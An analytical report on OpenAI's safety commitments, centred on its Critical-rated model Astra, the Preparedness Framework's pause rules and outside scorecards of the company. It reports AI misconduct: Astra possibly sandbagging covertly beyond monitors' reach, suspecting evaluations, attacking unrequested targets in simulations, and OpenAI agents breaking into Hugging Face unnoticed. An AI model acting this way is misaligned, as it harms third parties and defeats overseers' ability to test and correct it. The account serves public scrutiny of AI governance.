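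Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better, and in one test they caught every attack. They are less useful for detecting deliberate underperformance, where the only visible action may be a wrong answer. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI did not report that Astra had done so on its own initiative. But the Preparedness Framework depends on tests of what a model can do, and a model that hid its abilities could appear to be below a threshold it had crossed.

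OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to follow safety restrictions and that monitoring is only a second layer of defence. This argument is reasonable if the alignment tests are trustworthy, but Astra increasingly suspected it was being tested during them. As monitoring gets weaker, OpenAI has to rely more on these tests, even though their results are also becoming weaker evidence.

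OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not publish the limit, so outsiders can't check whether a later model has crossed it.

### Astra under the 2023 and 2025 rules

Only the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework applied to Astra, but assessing the model under the 2023 version too shows whether OpenAI's rules became more cautious.

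| Question | 2023 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is Astra at hacking? | At least high, possibly critical | Critical |
| May OpenAI keep developing it? | Yes, if its score with safeguards is high or lower | Not until OpenAI has specified safeguards for Critical models |
| May OpenAI release it? | Only if its score with safeguards is medium or lower | Yes, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

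Astra clearly meets the 2023 rules' definition of "high" for cybersecurity, since it can develop valuable attacks on well-protected software by itself. It is harder to say whether it meets the definition of "critical". A model could reach that level by finding and exploiting flaws "across all software projects", which Astra could not do, judging by Irregular's tests. A model could also reach it by planning and carrying out new attacks on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal, and OpenAI has not said whether Astra can do this.

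If Astra was only at the high level, OpenAI could have kept developing it without a pause. If it was at the critical level, OpenAI would also have needed dependable evidence that the model would not start such attacks unprompted. UK AISI's results would then have been a problem, because in some of its simulations Astra attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack.

To release Astra, OpenAI would have had to lower the model's hacking score to medium. It might have done so by restricting access, since ordinary customers could rarely get a working attack out of the model. OpenAI also hired four private groups to defeat the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet the company's criteria.

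But the old limit applied to every category, including model autonomy. A model scored high in that category if it could do open-ended, original machine-learning work that was a significant step towards AI improving itself. Astra can debug OpenAI's research experiments and write fast code for its chips, so it may well have scored high. OpenAI could hardly have added a safeguard to lower that score, because programming is one of the main things it sells. Under the 2023 rules, Astra's ability to do AI research could therefore have blocked its release even if the hacking safeguards were good enough.

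The release is easier to justify under the 2025 rules. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed a private report on the safeguards and made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. As far as outsiders can tell, the company followed its procedure. But they can't judge whether the safeguards were good enough, because the framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

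The question is harder to answer for development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI planned in August to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But the framework's rule for a Critical model is to "halt further development". Mowshowitz had understood the critical level to mean "do not train further", and ideally to go back to an earlier version of the model.

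### Did OpenAI keep its own rule?

OpenAI has a decent defence. The halt applies once a model has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had announced only that Astra might have reached it. The framework requires the company to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and OpenAI did that at once. The rule also requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards, but not to publish them. On 18 August, ten days before the large run restarted, OpenAI's post described the isolation and monitoring it required for Astra.

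However, OpenAI had been stricter about the High level, which it applied to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3-Codex without firm proof that they had reached it. If it had applied the same standard to Astra, the halt would have begun on 7 August. At that point OpenAI was still introducing the new security controls and let some work on the model continue.

OpenAI also published nothing before 28 August that it called a standard for Critical models. Its 18 August post lists measures, but not how well they must work or what evidence would show that they do. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had set "higher bars" for the large runs, but did not say what they were. It had also planned to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but did not do so.

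OpenAI may therefore have followed the letter of the rule, but only because it decides when a model counts as Critical. If the duty to halt starts with a formal finding, a company can avoid it by finishing the safeguards before making the finding. There is no evidence that OpenAI timed its finding to avoid a halt, and it told the public about its suspicions within a day. Still, this was the first real test of the rule, and it did not halt Astra's development.

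### Two views of the pause

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, thought the pause was a good sign and a possible model for the future. In posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means a lab gives itself "enough time", rather than a fixed period, to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because it has to. By this definition, whether a pause of two weeks or six months is long enough depends on what the company has to fix.

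Altman presented the pause in much the same way. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", and told the journalist Alex Heath that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". That is a striking admission from a chief executive whose company is preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also disclosed the pause voluntarily, and delayed its most important new model while competing with Anthropic for the lead.

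Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said it did not need a pause for its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two companies seem to have agreed that development may continue if the safeguards are good enough, but they reached different conclusions about whether their own were ready. After Hugging Face, it would have been hard for OpenAI to claim that its safeguards were ready.

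The main reason not to give OpenAI too much credit is that it paused after its agents had attacked another company and gone unnoticed for days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that closely watching what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". Some of what OpenAI introduced in August was therefore overdue. A company growing more cautious as its models improved would ideally have monitored all its powerful agents before the accident.

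Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. He told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Astra made verification harder, because its reasoning is harder to monitor and it more often suspects that it is being tested.

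In one respect, OpenAI has become more cautious than Altman promised in 2023. His promise to change the company's plans if the risks grew covered only deployment. With the 2026 pause, OpenAI also changed how it trained models, and it wrote that the risks of developing and testing them internally were growing. Gradual release does not reduce those risks, because they arise before the public has seen the model.

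### The weeks after Astra

OpenAI returned to its usual pace after releasing Astra. On 22 September it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for cybersecurity and biology, and gave them the safeguards it had used for GPT-5.6 rather than the stricter set it had built for Astra. The framework allows this because neither model was Critical. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of hacking prompts, compared with 91.5% for Astra on the same prompts. But GPT-6 Sol's reasoning was easier to trust because it was much less able than Astra to control what it wrote there, so the decline in monitoring is not the same across the GPT-6 family.

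A week later OpenAI introduced dots, "always-on agents built to handle everything", which run on Astra. They came out 26 days after the model, a shorter wait between releases than Scott Alexander had asked for in 2023. That is very little time to learn how people use and misuse the first model a company has ever rated Critical, especially before building always-on agents on it.

Altman promised that OpenAI would change its deployment plans if the balance between benefits and harms shifted. OpenAI delayed Astra by some weeks and restricted part of it, but the promise cannot yet be tested, because only OpenAI judges whether the balance has shifted and it has not announced a shift.

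## Why do some assessments rate OpenAI highly while critics list broken promises?

The assessments mostly compare OpenAI with other AI companies, and it does well in that comparison, especially when they count only what the companies publish about themselves. Critics mostly compare OpenAI with its own earlier statements, and they also use leaks, lawsuits and press reports. The evidence suggests that OpenAI is ahead of most rivals and has also broken promises.

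### First place on the White House commitments

OpenAI's best result came in Wang and colleagues' August 2025 study of the White House commitments, where it ranked first of 16 companies with a score of 83.3%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

For each of the study's 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, a company earned a point if its own public documents supported a yes. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. (Two people answering at random would agree about half the time.) The whole team then settled the other 117 cases and attributed many of the disagreements to vague wording, such as a commitment to "protecting children" with no standard for what would be enough.

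OpenAI earned 25 points. It missed the indicators on:

- running a programme to detect insider threats
- reporting its model's limitations
- reporting which uses the model is suited to
- empowering its trust and safety teams
- helping citizens understand AI, which no company achieved

Some of these judgements were strict. The researchers gave no point for the $2 million AI education fund that OpenAI had launched with Microsoft, because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its limits or impact. They noted that OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee but found no mention of a trust and safety team.

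The number of indicators also varies between commitments. Public reporting has seven and rewards for finding flaws has two, so a simple count gives reporting more than three times the weight. To check whether this helps OpenAI, one can score each commitment separately and take the average:

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous behaviour | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 of 4 | 100% |
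| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | 66.7% |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| Research on harms to society | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 66.7% |
| **Simple count** | **25 of 30** | **83.3%** |
| **Average of the eight scores** | | **85%** |

The weighting makes little difference, and OpenAI comes first with or without it. Its lead over Anthropic on the unweighted count is only one point, which is small given that the scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of the cases. However, four of Anthropic's 24 points were for marking AI-generated audio and images, and it got them automatically because it doesn't generate either.

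### What counted as evidence

A much more important reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. This was a fair way to compare companies, since each decides what to publish. But the researchers also gave credit for a step in the right direction "even if companies simultaneously demonstrated contradictory behavior".

OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research because it had written the Preparedness Framework, although it disbanded its Superalignment team in the same period. The point is defensible because OpenAI did publish safety research, but a yes-or-no question can't show whether a company is doing more or less of that research than before.

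The rule can also hurt a company that does good work without publishing the details. The researchers found no evidence that OpenAI had a programme to detect insider threats, but it may well have had one all along, since the company wrote in February 2025 that it had made "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards".

This test left out most of the promises OpenAI departed from. The White House commitments do not cover independent audits, the 20% compute pledge or the cap on investors' returns. The evidence also stops at the end of 2024, before OpenAI dropped its promise to have its risk evaluations audited.

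The researchers are academics who want companies to disclose more, and the only funding they list is a Stanford fellowship. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, has also been involved in the EU's codes of practice for AI, work that they describe as unrelated. They question whether commitments this vague are meaningful, and they do not treat a high score as proof that a company kept its word.

### Second place with a C

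In July 2026, OpenAI ranked second of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but its grade fell to a C from a C+ the previous winter. It scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth on the institute's scale.

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using company documents, safety benchmarks, journalism and a survey that OpenAI answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The overall score is the average of the six areas. The top three companies did as follows:

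| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** |

Because the reviewers could use journalism and court cases, they considered harms that the White House study had to ignore. For example, OpenAI had earned a point for protecting children there because it worked with two child-protection organisations. The Index reviewers instead pointed to a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, which alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. (The case began after the White House study's cut-off date, but the rule on evidence would have excluded it anyway.)

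The reviewers also criticised the leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's changing position on state laws. OpenAI had disclosed that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so the reviewers advised it to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

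The Index doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises. Its reviewers apply their own standards of good practice, so a company could earn an A without having promised anything. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. OpenAI never promised to support such a ban. The Index uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in or the training pause that followed. The individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so the results are harder to check than those of the White House study, which published a reason for every score.

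Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had accused OpenAI of not following its own plan for GPT-5.3-Codex. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. A panel with different views might have given every company better grades, but it is less clear that the top companies would have ranked in a different order.

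### The lists of broken promises

ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* takes the opposite approach and collects only contradictions. ControlAI campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI, and its list sets what AI companies and their leaders have said beside what they did. Its entries on OpenAI include these:

| What OpenAI or Altman said | What ControlAI sets against it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI understands the need for AI regulation | It lobbied the EU to reduce regulation |
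| OpenAI is a nonprofit so that it can "stay accountable to humanity as a whole" | Altman told shareholders that it might become a for-profit corporation |
| If AI goes badly, it could mean "lights out for all of us" | Altman now says AGI will "change the world much less than we think" |

None of these is strictly a broken promise. People can revise a forecast in good faith, and a company can support regulation in general but oppose parts of a particular law. The entry on the nonprofit is the strongest, because it concerns a safeguard that OpenAI had told the public to rely on. ControlAI's suspicion was half right, since OpenAI later removed the profit cap but kept the nonprofit in control. The list values OpenAI at $80 billion, a 2024 figure, so it is a poor guide to what the company has done since.

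*The OpenAI Files*, which the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published in June 2025, is much more thorough. It draws on legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports, and much of it concerns the company's leaders, especially Altman, according to Nolan's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025). Nolan recalls, for example, that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Neither scorecard measures leaders' honesty, but such accounts matter for deciding whether to trust OpenAI to keep promises that nobody can check. They don't, however, show that it broke any particular promise.

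Both groups wanted to influence OpenAI's restructuring, which was still undecided. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls the company an "unaccountable Big Tech giant" and warns that the restructuring would weaken its legal obligations. According to Field's *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, the groups say that none of OpenAI's competitors funded the work. OpenAI later subpoenaed the Midas Project, so at least one of the critics is in open conflict with the company. The project's director, Tyler Johnston, discussed the subpoena on a podcast run by the Future of Life Institute, so the critics also know one another.

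The Midas Project also gave OpenAI credit in February 2025, when it examined a different question, whether companies had published the safety policies they promised at the Seoul summit. It found companies fell short, but noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic addressed serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

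The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard now tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them, a useful record that the White House study could not provide. But a company with detailed rules gives a watchdog more possible violations to find than a company with none. DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework to violate, and both received failing grades in the Index.

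### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI reported on its own progress in February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit, when it had an obvious interest in looking responsible. The report covers its commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and lists its work with outside testers, its agreements with the British and American governments, the Frontier Model Forum, and six system cards. Outsiders can confirm most of this.

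OpenAI's account leaves out less flattering facts. It dated GPT-4o's system card to August 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had released the model in May. It described the company's safety teams but not the closure of the Superalignment team. It did not mention audits, although the Preparedness Framework still promised them. OpenAI also did not go through the commitments one by one, so readers can't tell which ones it thought it had met. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment, and they point to a web page where Anthropic matches each of its commitments to what it has done.

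### Were they only opinions?

OpenAI's defenders can fairly say that critics sometimes treat the opinions in its 2023 posts as pledges. For example, Altman only suggested that developers might agree on compute limits.

This defence does not work for the audit clause or the 20% compute pledge, because OpenAI worded both as promises. It has also become weaker since California's SB 53 took effect. Fortune noted in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex that the commitments disputed in that case are now legally binding.

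### Should plans change with the evidence?

A better defence is that a company should revise its plans as it learns, and shouldn't keep a bad safety rule just because it published it. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "a living document" in its February 2025 report, and replaced the framework's release rule two months later.

But this defence depends on OpenAI honestly explaining what it used to think and why it changed its mind. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting the history" of GPT-2, the language model it announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a partial version because it feared malicious uses, then released the full model months later. Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

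In a new post, "How we think about safety and alignment", OpenAI attributed this to outdated thinking. It said that people who expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap will treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that it had treated GPT-2 this way. It now saw AGI as arriving gradually, so it preferred to release systems and learn from how people use them.

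Brundage, who was closely involved in the 2019 decision on GPT-2, replied that none of the caution had assumed a sudden leap. OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which he called "100% consistent" with its current approach. Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) reports that Brundage praised most of OpenAI's post but feared it set a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

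The facts support Brundage, though he has a personal stake in how people remember the decision. A staged release is a form of gradual deployment, whatever its planners believed about AGI. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI couldn't be sure of that in advance, and it lost little by waiting a few months. The same post also did not mention staged deployment. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who later joined the Index panel, told Nolan that OpenAI had not "made the case that new standards are better than earlier standards".

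Some of OpenAI's later changes meet that test better than others. The company gave a convincing technical reason when it stopped rerunning capability tests to measure safeguards, and it cited the recent jump in AI capabilities when it endorsed binding regulation in September 2026. But it removed the audit clause without explanation, and it dropped the profit cap to raise money, a reason unrelated to new evidence about safety.

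### Did rivals do any better?

The assessments partly support the defence that OpenAI's rivals did no better. No company in the Index scored above a C+, and the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". ControlAI also lists contradictions by Anthropic, such as saying it would not advance the state of the art and then advertising a model as raising the industry bar.

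Still, Anthropic matched or beat OpenAI in every area of the Index except risk assessment, where both got a C+ but the institute put OpenAI slightly ahead. Anthropic also earned all seven points for public reporting in the White House study, while OpenAI earned five. So at least one rival did better in areas that OpenAI could have improved on its own.

Comparing OpenAI with its rivals is most relevant to promises that are hard for one company to keep alone. A company that slows down by itself may lose its place to a less careful one, and in 2023 there were few qualified auditors to hire. The comparison is much less relevant to the 20% compute pledge, which OpenAI could have kept whatever its competitors did.
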